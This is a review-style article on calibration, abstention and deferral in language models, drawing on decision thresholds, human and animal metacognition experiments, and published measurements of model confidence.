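# Calibration and deferral in language models: what output confidence shows about the decision to answer

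## What are calibration, abstention and deferral, and what would a should-I-answer variable be?

A large language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing one. It does this even when its training didn't supply the information a user wants. For example, a user might ask who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, a sample question from the experiments in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists four options: Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. The correct answer is Sugeno.

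The model can name Sugeno, or name somebody else and be wrong. It can also abstain, which means declining to answer because of doubt, for example by saying "I don't know". Or it can defer, which means passing the question to a search engine, a larger model or a librarian. If the instructions rule out abstention, whatever the model produces is a forced answer. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers.

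Refusal here means declining because a request looks harmful, which is a separate decision from declining out of doubt. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) counts both as abstention, since the user goes without an answer either way. However, a model that declines the Rosenblatt question out of doubt may have judged its own knowledge quite well, whereas declining it as harmful would misjudge the request.

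A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A should-I-answer variable is a hypothetical internal estimate that a model would consult to decide whether to answer. Because people often hold back when they are unsure, we may assume that a calibrated model that holds back is consulting such an estimate. Whether models have one is a question about their internal workings, but most of the evidence consists of confidence numbers taken from their outputs, so it matters where those numbers come from.

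### Where a confidence number comes from

The most direct source of a confidence score is the model's own output distribution. Kumaran and colleagues measured the probabilities each model assigned to the tokens 1 to 4 immediately after the prompt's final word, "Answer:", and used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. This is called log-probability confidence because software usually reports the logarithms. It suits questions with visible options and one-token labels. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that it is harder to use on open questions, because the model has to divide its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

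With open questions, an experimenter can instead ask the same question many times, leaving some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often one answer recurs. If nine replies in ten name Sugeno, the confidence is 0.9. A person or a program must then decide which differently worded replies agree. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the model itself produced two independent responses, judged whether they were consistent, and abstained if they were not. Repeated sampling only measures how stable an answer is, and a model that has absorbed a false claim may repeat it every time.

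Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states when asked. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model the question, the options and its own earlier answer, and asked it to pick one of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale.

Kadavath and colleagues introduced two further signals, P(True) and P(IK). To measure P(True), the experimenter asks the model whether an answer it has proposed is true or false, and reads the probability it assigns to "true". The model judged its answers better when it was first shown several of its own attempts at the question. P(IK), short for "I know", is estimated before the model answers. The researchers trained an extra output layer to predict from the question alone whether the model would get it right, and compared the prediction with the fraction of the model's sampled answers that were correct.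 They noted that such a predictor may learn how hard a question is in general rather than what this particular model knows.

These signals also differ in the access they require. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) separates black-box signals, such as verbal ratings and repeated sampling, from white-box signals, such as token probabilities and internal states. Anyone with a chat window can collect the black-box signals.

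### Calibration curves and expected calibration error

To draw a calibration curve, an experimenter collects answers with their confidences, groups those with similar confidence, and plots the share of correct answers in each group against the group's average confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The same standard applies to weather forecasters, in that it should rain on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues take this standard from the statistician Dawid.

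Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to a single number. Take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weight it by the group's share of all answers, and add up:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here are twenty invented answers in three groups.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
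| 0.30 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.14, which means that confidence differs from accuracy by 14 percentage points on average. Most of that gap comes from the answers about which the model was most confident. Some of the error in the top row would be there for any model, because a group of four answers can't be exactly 30% correct. The ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. Kadavath and colleagues used ten groups with equal numbers of answers, while other researchers divide the confidence scale into intervals of equal width, and the two methods can give different figures for the same data.

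A decision to answer also depends on discrimination, which is whether the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Calibration does not measure this. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If all answers within each row of the table have the same confidence, the AUROC is 0.68. The next example keeps the same twenty answers and changes only their confidence.

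| Confidence attached to the same twenty answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, as in the first table | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| 0.25, 0.50 and 0.70 for the same three groups | 0 | 0.68 |
| 0.55 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 for each correct answer, 0.50 for each wrong one | 0.445 | 1 |

Replacing the original numbers with 0.25, 0.50 and 0.70 removes all the calibration error but doesn't make them any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Temperature scaling does something similar by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues chose the constant that minimised ECE on 1,000 separate questions, and they treat AUROC as unaffected because the order of the confidences stays the same. With four options, the order almost always stays the same, but it can change. For example, a question with 0.52 on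 one option and 0.16 on each of the others ranks above a question split evenly between two options. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers the 0.52 to about 0.38 but leaves the even split at 0.50, which reverses the ranking.

A predictor that reports the overall average, here 0.55, for every case is calibrated, but it cannot pick out a single question to avoid. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, call this marginal calibration, the weakest form. Even a model with good discrimination may have the same curve as another model that works quite differently inside.

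### When answering pays

How sure a model should be before it answers depends on what a mistake costs. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed stating the cost in the prompt. The instruction begins "Answer only if you are > t confident", and the scoring follows: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a loss of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, answering earns on average

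p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

and abstaining earns 0. Answering pays when the expression is above 0. Multiplying through by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p − pt > t − pt, and since pt appears on both sides, what remains is p > t. The number t is the answering threshold.

Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 text misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) If a model is 60% sure of Sugeno, its expected score for answering is 0.2 points at t = 0.5 and −0.6 at t = 0.75. It should therefore answer in the first case and abstain in the second, even though its knowledge is the same. At t = 0 mistakes carry no penalty, so the model should always guess, as it should under an ordinary accuracy score.

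The reasoning is much older than language models. Chow (1957), working on machines that recognise printed characters, assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimum rejection rule now known as Chow's rule, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a modern statement of it. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the expected loss from answering is 1 − p, so the system should answer only when p exceeds 1 − c. With c = 0.2, for example, it needs to be more than 80% sure. This is the same threshold with t = 1 − c. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general rule for when some errors are worse than others, which is that the system should answer when the expected loss from answering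 is below the loss from rejecting.

Chow's rule assumes correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the probability estimates contain errors. Such errors lower the score in the twenty-answer example. At t = 0.75, the original model answers the ten questions on which its confidence is 0.90, gaining 7 points and losing 9, for a score of −2. After correction, its highest confidence is 0.70, so it abstains on every question and scores 0.

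Discrimination matters just as much. At t = 0.5, the model that assigns 0.55 confidence to every answer answers all twenty questions and scores 11 − 9 = 2. The corrected model answers only the ten questions it is most confident about and scores 7 − 3 = 4, although both models have an ECE of zero. Answering the middle group, which is exactly at the threshold, would not change the corrected model's score.

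### Passing the question on

Deferral also depends on the chance that whoever receives the question will get it right. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, when all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer if the expert's probability of being correct on the question exceeds that of the model's best answer. If the model gives Sugeno a probability of 0.6, it should defer to a historian of engineering who would be right nine times in ten, but keep the question if the alternative is a passer-by who would be right one time in four. If there is a penalty for consulting the expert, it is subtracted from the expert's probability before the two are compared.

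Deferral has no fixed confidence threshold. A model that is 85% sure should defer to an expert who is right 90% of the time if asking has no downside, and a model that is 30% sure should answer if every available expert is less accurate. Two equally confident models may therefore defer at different rates because their estimates of the expert's accuracy differ, even if both use their confidence correctly.

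The engineering field that builds such systems is called "learning to defer", and it usually assigns the choice to a separate component, the rejector. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the rejector must be calibrated finely enough to identify which cases the system handles better and which the expert does. That may be impossible when the expert relies on information the system cannot observe, such as what a doctor has learned from years of treating one patient.

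### Who applies the threshold

An "I don't know" can come from two different arrangements. In the first, the model produces an answer and a confidence score, and outside software withholds the answer if the score is below a threshold. Wen and colleagues describe much of the earlier work this way, with the system's designer choosing the threshold. Confidence determines the outcome here because an engineer built the system that way, so the outcome doesn't show whether the model itself uses its confidence for anything.

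In the second arrangement, the model itself produces the abstention. Kumaran and colleagues let models choose "5", an extra option for questions with no clearly correct answer. Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) present *GLiDE*, a model that picks from listed options without writing out its reasoning. In knowledge tasks, they include "I don't know" as an ordinary candidate answer and train the model to choose it where an earlier version had low confidence. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to adjust their abstentions to a target stated in the prompt, with no external rule to convert confidence into a decision. Only abstentions that the model produces itself can be evidence for a should-I-answer variable, and even they are not enough. A model could learn to say "I don't know" to every question about minor engineering prizes, and often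 be right to, without estimating its own knowledge.

### Four tests for a should-I-answer variable

Researchers can look for such a variable in a model's activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. In most current language models, each layer adds its results to a running sum, called the residual stream, and passes the sum on. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some quantity from the activations, such as whether the model's answer will be correct. If the probe succeeds on new questions, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

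Activation steering tests whether a model uses a direction in its activations by adding that direction and observing whether behaviour changes. To find a direction for confidence, Kumaran and colleagues took one group of questions on which a model's confidence in its best option exceeded its confidence in abstaining by a wide margin, and another on which the margin was narrow. They subtracted the narrow group's average activations from the wide group's, then added small multiples of the difference, or of its reverse, to the model's activations on other questions.

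A candidate internal state has to pass four tests before it deserves the name.

1. It carries information about whether answering is warranted. Its value should be higher on questions this model will get right than on those it will get wrong, and the difference should hold up among questions of equal general difficulty. Otherwise the state may only register that a question is obscure.

2. It predicts the decision. When abstention is available, low values should go with abstaining and high values with answering, and the link should survive after allowing for the topic and wording of the question. A state that tracks correctness and has no relation to what the model then does would be monitoring without control, in the terms psychologists use for people.

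3. Changing it changes the decision. If researchers raise the value and leave the question alone, the model should abstain less, and if they lower it the model should abstain more. Correlation cannot settle this, since a third factor, such as how often a name appeared in the training data, could drive both the state and the abstention.

4. It is distinct from both the threshold and the decision. Raising the penalty for mistakes should move the threshold and leave the estimate where it was; supplying a document that contains the answer should move the estimate and leave the threshold alone. The estimate should also be there when the model has to give a forced answer and there is no decision to encode.

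The requirement of distinctness is probably the hardest to meet. Under Chow's rule, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* observes, a system that needs to be 80% sure only has to determine whether the true figure is above 80%, not whether it is 88% or 96%. A network could therefore learn when to abstain from a single yes-or-no signal, with no graded estimate of confidence. Steering results are open to a similar doubt, because the margin that Kumaran and colleagues used to sort their questions already includes the model's confidence in abstaining. The direction they obtained may therefore carry some of the decision along with the confidence. Their framework has one stage that forms confidence and another that compares it with a threshold, but they offer it as a description of the function the model performs and make no claim about how the network implements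 it.

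## How do people decide to withhold an answer, and do language models resemble them?

Psychologists studied the decision to withhold an answer long before anyone asked about it in language models. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, give the example of a witness who has sworn to tell the whole truth and nothing but the truth. She has to report everything she remembers to tell the whole truth, but leave out anything she may have got wrong to tell nothing but the truth. For each question, she must therefore weigh the risk of omitting something true against the risk of saying something false, and either answer or say "I don't remember".

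### Monitoring and control

In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, a person retrieves the best available candidate answer from memory. The person then judges how likely it is to be right (monitoring), and volunteers it if that probability reaches a criterion or withholds it otherwise (control). The criterion depends on the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one, so it plays the same role as the answering threshold in Chow's rule. The model is deliberately schematic and does not describe how memory retrieval works.

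When people are free to skip questions, judging their reports takes two scores, one for quantity and one for accuracy. Suppose five people were present at an event and a witness names three of them. Her quantity score is 60%, because she named three of the five, and her accuracy score is 100%, because everyone she named was there. If she also names someone who was absent, her accuracy score drops to 75% and her quantity score stays the same. When every question requires an answer, the two scores are equal.

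Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students at the University of Haifa the same 60 general-knowledge questions twice. Some students produced the answers themselves (recall) and others chose from five options (recognition). In the first round, they had to answer every question and rate the chance that each answer was right. In the second, they could skip questions without losing money. A correct answer earned one shekel, and a wrong one cost one shekel for some students and ten for others.

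| Test | Forced answers: share correct | Penalty of 1: accuracy | Penalty of 1: quantity | Penalty of 10: accuracy | Penalty of 10: quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 46.7% | 76.4% | 38.0% | 88.1% | 38.5% |
| Recognition | 63.5% | 84.4% | 47.3% | 91.1% | 43.6% |

Only 1.1% of answers changed between rounds, so nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from leaving answers out. The students who faced the heavier penalty happened to know more to begin with. After adjustment for this difference across both tests, the heavier penalty raised accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7% and lowered quantity from 44.6% to 39.1%. Without the adjustment, it appears not to have lowered quantity in the recall test.

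The first-round ratings predicted what the students did in the second round. Average confidence was 0.89 for answers they volunteered and 0.29 for answers they withheld. For each student, Koriat and Goldsmith looked for the single cut-off that best reproduced the choices, and these cut-offs accounted for 92% of all decisions. The average cut-off was 0.61 when an error cost one shekel and 0.84 when it cost ten. The best cut-offs for payoffs like these are 0.50 and 0.91, so the students adjusted in the right direction but not far enough.

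The students also relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified, presumably because they had no better basis for deciding whether to answer. Koriat and Goldsmith measured this with gamma, a rank correlation for which 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the recall test, gamma was 0.97 between confidence and volunteering an answer, but 0.87 between confidence and being correct. In the recognition test, the figures were 0.93 and 0.68.

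### Questions that mislead people

The clearest evidence that monitoring and control are separate comes from deceptive questions, which people answer confidently but wrongly. For example, many people say that the capital of Australia is Sydney. In a second experiment, 30 students answered a mix of deceptive, standard and very hard questions, and lost one shekel for each error.

Average confidence was 0.31 on the standard questions and 0.32 on the deceptive ones, but 28% of the forced answers were correct on the standard questions and only 12% on the deceptive ones. Confidence also hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones on the deceptive questions, with a gamma of 0.26 compared with 0.90 on the standard questions. The students still relied on confidence in much the same way when deciding whether to answer. The gamma between confidence and volunteering was 0.88 on the deceptive questions,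 and the estimated criteria were similar, at 0.63 for deceptive questions and 0.68 for standard ones. Being free to skip questions raised accuracy to 75% on the standard questions but only to 21% on the deceptive ones, below the 50% the students needed to break even.

Deceptive questions are also harder, which might explain the difference. To check, Koriat and Goldsmith mixed standard questions with very hard ones so that, when students had to answer every question, they got about the same share right as on the deceptive set. Accuracy on this mixture still rose to 63% when the students could skip questions.

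In the first experiment, rating every answer beforehand might have encouraged students to rely on their ratings when they later decided what to skip. In this experiment, half the students took the free round first, and the general pattern was the same. But order did affect the criterion, which averaged 0.75 when the forced round came first and 0.56 when the free round did.

People can also hold back by giving a less precise answer. Someone who can't remember whether a treaty dates from 1951 or 1953 can say "the early fifties". Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended the model to cover the level of detail in an answer, and their preliminary results suggest that people adjust this strategically too. An experiment that counts only abstentions will miss this kind of caution, in models as well as in people.

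### Animals that can decline a test

An animal can't say "I don't remember", so experimenters let it decline a memory test instead. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* describes the usual arrangement, in which the animal can take the test for a large reward if it is correct, or decline for a small guaranteed one. If the small reward is worth 60% of the large one to the animal, taking the test is the better choice when its chance of being correct is above 60%.

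Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, showed macaques a picture and, after a delay, tested whether they could pick it out from others. On some trials a monkey could decline the test and get a less preferred food, but it had to decide before the test pictures appeared. According to the summary in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, the monkeys declined tests after long delays, and their accuracy fell as the delay grew but stayed high when they had the option of declining.

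The main objection is that an animal could decline a memory test without consulting its memory, because it might have learned that tests after long delays rarely end in a reward. In tasks where an animal sorts stimuli into two categories, it might learn to avoid the ambiguous stimuli near the boundary. The same doubt arises about a language model that says "I don't know" to every question about minor engineering prizes.

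One way to answer the objection is to compare tests that the monkey chose to take with tests it had to take after the same delay. If the monkey based its decision only on the delay, it would do equally well on both. If it does better on the tests it chose, its decision must have depended on something that varied between trials with the same delay, most likely the strength of its memory.

Experimenters can also leave out the picture, so that there is nothing to remember. According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, monkeys tended to decline these tests as well, which a rule about delays would not explain. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, found that monkeys declined selectively across several tests of this general kind. Kornell, Son and Terrace had monkeys answer first and then bet on whether they were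 correct. A high bet earned a large reward if the answer was correct and nothing if it was wrong, and the monkeys bet high more often when they had been correct.

These controls rule out the possibility that the animal is following some simple rules about the stimuli, but they don't show what it uses to decide. Hampton (2019) concluded that monkeys are "sometimes metacognitive" and that only some of this metacognition appears to rest on introspection.

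Kepecs and colleagues (2008), in *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, dealt with the objection differently, in an experiment with rats. The rats smelled a mixture of two odours and went to one side or the other depending on which was stronger. The reward came after a delay, and a rat could give up waiting and start a new trial. The rats gave up more often after wrong choices than after correct ones, even when the mixture was the same, so avoiding difficult mixtures can't explain this. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, cite later work in which the time rats were willing to wait followed the same pattern as explicit confidence reports by people and monkeys. Kumaran and colleagues' abstention experiment on language models follows the design of these animal studies.

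### Signatures of confidence and their limits

If confidence can only be inferred from behaviour, it helps to know what pattern genuine confidence would produce. Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs (2016), in *A Mathematical Framework for Statistical Decision Confidence*, defined confidence as the probability that a choice is correct given the evidence, and derived several patterns, or signatures, from that definition. One is that as the evidence gets stronger, confidence rises for correct choices and falls for wrong ones.

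An invented example may help explain the part about wrong choices. A rat has to decide whether a mixture contains more of odour A or odour B, where s is the true excess of A over B. The rat senses s plus an error that is equally likely to be −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, and it chooses A if the result is above zero.

- If s = 1, the rat senses −3, −1, 1, 3 or 5. The values that lead to the correct choice are on average 3 units from zero, and those that lead to the wrong one are 2 units away.
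- If s = 3, the rat senses −1, 1, 3, 5 or 7. The values that lead to the correct choice are on average 4 units from zero, and the only one that leads to a mistake is 1 unit away.

A strong stimulus produces a mistake only when the sensed value falls just on the wrong side of zero, so the rat has little reason to be confident in that choice. But a rat that gave up waiting whenever the sensed value was close to zero would show the same signature of confidence without ever estimating its chance of being correct.

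Adler and Ma (2018), in *Limitations of Proposed Signatures of Bayesian Confidence*, showed that the signature depends on assumptions about how noisy the evidence is and how much the two categories overlap. It can therefore be absent from a system that computes the probability correctly and present in one that doesn't. They reached the same conclusion about another proposed signature, an average confidence of 0.75 when the evidence favours neither side. They recommended writing out rival accounts of the computation in full and comparing how well each fits the data. This applies equally to a language model whose confidence shows the expected pattern.

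### What would count as human-like deferral

The experiments with people suggest three criteria for calling a model's abstention or deferral human-like.

**It is graded with confidence.** The less sure the model is, the more often it should hold back.

When mistakes have worse consequences, the model should require more confidence before it answers, as the students did when the penalty rose to ten shekels.

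One criterion for resemblance is that the model withholds answers on the same kinds of question as people do. A model that met it would also share people's failures, such as being too ready to answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. Few developers would want that, so human-like deferral and good deferral are different goals.

Most comparisons of people and models concern the first and last of these. The studies below kept the penalty for a mistake fixed, so they can't show whether models respond to stakes. Other experiments test this by stating a penalty in the prompt.

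### Are models unsure about the same questions?

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, compared uncertainty in people and in 30 open-weight models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. They measured people's uncertainty by the time taken to answer or by the entropy of the group's answers, which is zero when everyone picks the same option and highest when the answers are evenly split. They calculated similar measures for the models from token probabilities.

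The human and model measures were weakly to moderately correlated. The correlation was clearest on 421 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions that older adults had answered, very weak on questions of opinion, and inconsistent on reading comprehension. When people and models answered the general-knowledge questions without answer options, almost none of the correlations were significant. Larger models were no more similar to people than smaller ones, and models fine-tuned to follow instructions were generally less similar than the versions they were tuned from.

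The models were nevertheless well calibrated on the open-ended questions. A model can therefore be well calibrated without being unsure about the same questions as people. This makes sense, because people and models know different things.

Moore and colleagues also report that the models were generally better calibrated than people, but differences in how they measured the two weaken the comparison. They calculated human error separately for each question. For the models, they grouped the questions, so overconfidence on some could offset underconfidence on others in the same group. They also inferred human confidence from entropy or response time. Koriat and Goldsmith asked people directly and found an average calibration error of 0.13 in their first experiment, compared with the 0.21 to 0.23 that Moore and colleagues calculated for people on multiple-choice questions.

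Entropy also measures disagreement within a group, which can be high even when each person is certain. If half of a group is sure that Australia's capital is Sydney and the other half is sure that it is Canberra, the entropy of the group's answers is at its maximum for two options.

The models' activations correlated more strongly with human uncertainty than their outputs did. A linear regression trained on the activations of one Gemma model predicted the entropy of people's answers with a correlation of about 0.6, while the best measure based on that model's output reached 0.32. Some of this advantage probably arises because the regression was fitted to the human data and the output measures were not. The models in this study had no option to abstain, so the results concern monitoring at most and do not test control.

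### Does confidence fall as questions get harder?

People's confidence falls as tests get harder, but not by enough, so they tend to overestimate how well they did on hard tests and underestimate how well they did on easy ones. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, looked for this pattern in Llama-3-70B, Claude-3-Sonnet and GPT-4o, all released in 2024, using high-school, college and expert questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were also overconfident on hard questions and sometimes underconfident on easy ones, but their confidence was less sensitive to difficulty than people's.

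The effect can be large. When GPT-4o gave its confidence along with each answer, it got 94.8% of the high-school biology questions right, with an ECE of 2.9 percentage points. On expert chemistry it got 35% right, with an ECE of 48.5 points. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence on chemistry was still about 83%, at most about 15 points lower than on biology, even though its accuracy was 60 points lower.

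However, some of this insensitivity comes from the way the researchers asked. In one condition GPT-4o answered ten questions and estimated how many it had got right, and its ECE on expert chemistry was 30.6. In another it only estimated how many it could answer, and its ECE was 16.1. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing facts interferes with judging confidence. Averaged over all nine tests, estimating without answering reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 17.9 to 13.2. (The paper's column of averages swaps the figures for GPT-4o and Claude-3-Sonnet; these are recalculated from the individual tests.) This didn't always help. Claude-3-Sonnet's ECE on college biology, which was easy for it, was 17.1 when it only made an estimate and 4.2 when it gave its confidence with each answer.

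Measured calibration also depends on how researchers obtain the model's confidence. On expert physics, Llama-3-70B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 47.0 when it stated its confidence and 25.5 when the researchers used its token probabilities. A model's stated confidence may therefore stay high on questions where its token probabilities are lower.

Xu and colleagues also told the models to answer as an expert or as a layman. The models stated higher confidence as experts and lower confidence as laymen, although their accuracy was similar. This suggests that stated confidence partly reflects how people expect an expert or a layman to sound. The researchers take the weak effect of difficulty on the models' confidence as a sign that models form confidence through a different mechanism than people do. But the same result could occur if models form a similar internal estimate and express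 it poorly in words.

### Do models hold back when people do?

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison closest to an actual decision. People and models read about two patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and chose which should receive the only available kidney. In one version, they could flip a coin instead.

People used the coin flip across most scenarios, but models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models but still much less often than people. Replacing the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information" changed the rate of indecision for some models, but it remained low.

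The researchers then fine-tuned four open-weight models on 3,960 decisions made by 132 people. None had expressed indecision before. Afterwards they expressed it in a substantial share of their responses, but these responses matched people's indecision poorly. More than 60% came in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person was undecided.

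No system could have matched these decisions perfectly, because two people given the same facts may decide differently. A small neural network trained only on this dataset predicted 66.6% of the decisions, and the best fine-tuned language model predicted 65.8%. Some of the mismatch may therefore reflect differences between the people deciding, which the patient descriptions don't contain.

Choosing a coin flip here is also different from saying "I don't know". The question has no agreed correct answer, so confidence can't be checked against accuracy, and a person may flip a coin because it seems fair rather than because they are in doubt. The study shows that these models rarely express indecision about a moral choice even when they can, but not how they would handle a factual question they are likely to get wrong.

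### Similar behaviour, different mechanisms

A future model could meet all three criteria without deciding the way people do. If people disagree about a question, the text they write about it will probably contain conflicting answers, and a model trained on that text may divide its probability between those answers. Its uncertainty would then resemble theirs even if it had not assessed its own knowledge. Fine-tuning could similarly make its abstentions resemble people's by teaching it which questions they tend to decline.

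Steyvers and Peters describe a parallel between human confidence and a method for estimating a model's confidence. One theory holds that people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree with each other. Repeated sampling similarly estimates a model's confidence from how well its answers agree. The resemblance can mislead, because in the theory the person's own mind registers the agreement, whereas a researcher counts the model's matching answers and the model may have no access to the result.

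Language models may also differ from people in how they form confidence. Many researchers think that human confidence depends on a second-order representation, a separate evaluation of the internal states that led to the answer. Language models may not form one unless their design includes it or a prompt asks for it. If a model did form one and also used it to decide whether to answer, that representation would be a natural candidate for a should-I-answer variable.

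Language models might consult an internal estimate of their own knowledge even if they don't withhold the same answers as people, because they know different things. For example, a model might know every winner of the Rosenblatt Award but be unsure about things that most people find obvious. If it relied on an accurate estimate of its knowledge, it would answer questions about the award that most people would decline, and decline some questions that most people would answer.

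## How well calibrated are language models, and what produces the calibration?

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The resulting base model is often well calibrated. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, but usually makes it overconfident. A claim that language models are calibrated means little unless it specifies the training stage, the kind of answer and where the confidence number comes from.

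### The first large studies

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on several collections of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. When the model only had to reply with the letter of an option, the largest models' probabilities closely matched the share of correct answers. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt, but got worse when the model had to write out the chosen option in full.

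Calibration also got worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option. Even the largest model chose this option too rarely, and worked examples didn't help. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model can be calibrated on ordinary multiple-choice questions just by weighing the options against each other. To use "none of the above" properly, it has to judge whether any option is right, which is closer to what abstention requires.

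P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct, was poorly calibrated without worked examples and usually close to 50%. Twenty examples made it reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall. The examples improved calibration more than discrimination. Models also had more trouble telling right from wrong among their own answers than among those of smaller models.

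The researchers trained P(IK), which relies on the question alone, by fine-tuning the whole model on the results of 30 sampled answers per question. They then tested whether a predictor trained only on trivia worked on other tasks.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
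| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The trivia predictor could still rank questions on the new tasks, although on stories it was not much better than chance. Its calibration transferred less well, as it was mostly underconfident and gave uniformly low scores on stories. An answering threshold chosen on trivia would therefore have rejected many questions that the model could answer.

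P(IK) did respond to new information, as a variable used to decide whether to answer would have to. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model gave a P(IK) of 18%. P(IK) rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although the model's P(IK) training had included no such articles.

Another experiment tested whether P(IK) reflects a model's knowledge of its own abilities or only a general sense of difficulty. It trained P(IK) on two models, A and B, that had learned from different text. On questions that only A got right, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On questions that only B got right, it was 0.477 for B and 0.408 for A. Each predictor contained some information about its own model, but the differences were small. Because the training altered the whole model, P(IK) shows what a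 model can learn to report about itself, but not that the original model used this information to decide anything.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of the two training stages. Its calibration curves for part of MMLU show that GPT-4 was highly calibrated before post-training and significantly less so afterwards. The two versions scored about the same on average on a separate set of multiple-choice exams, which suggests that post-training distorted the model's confidence without changing its knowledge much.

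### More recent measurements

The same problem appears in other chat models. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, 2024) tested 15 of them on five sets of multiple-choice questions, and their updated 2025 results include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Most of the models gave their chosen answers probabilities above 0.95 even when only 60% of those answers were correct. More accurate models were no better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.07), but their log-probability confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. The Llama 3.1 models had much lower calibration error than the Llama 3.0 models despite similar accuracy, so training details seem to matter more for calibration than general ability does.

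Some models often report complete certainty. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o reported a probability of exactly 1 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini did so on 45.7%.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration over the meanings of answers to open questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question and counted different wordings of the same answer together. In more than 650 experiments on models of up to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. This included models with fewer than a billion parameters, whereas Kadavath and colleagues found that small models were worse calibrated. The results may differ because small models have trouble with the lettered multiple-choice format itself.

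Base models were calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately, but underconfident when they first wrote out their reasoning. On grade-school problems, their most common answer after reasoning was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of the samples. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on the grade-school problems, but overconfident on a set of mostly competition-level problems.

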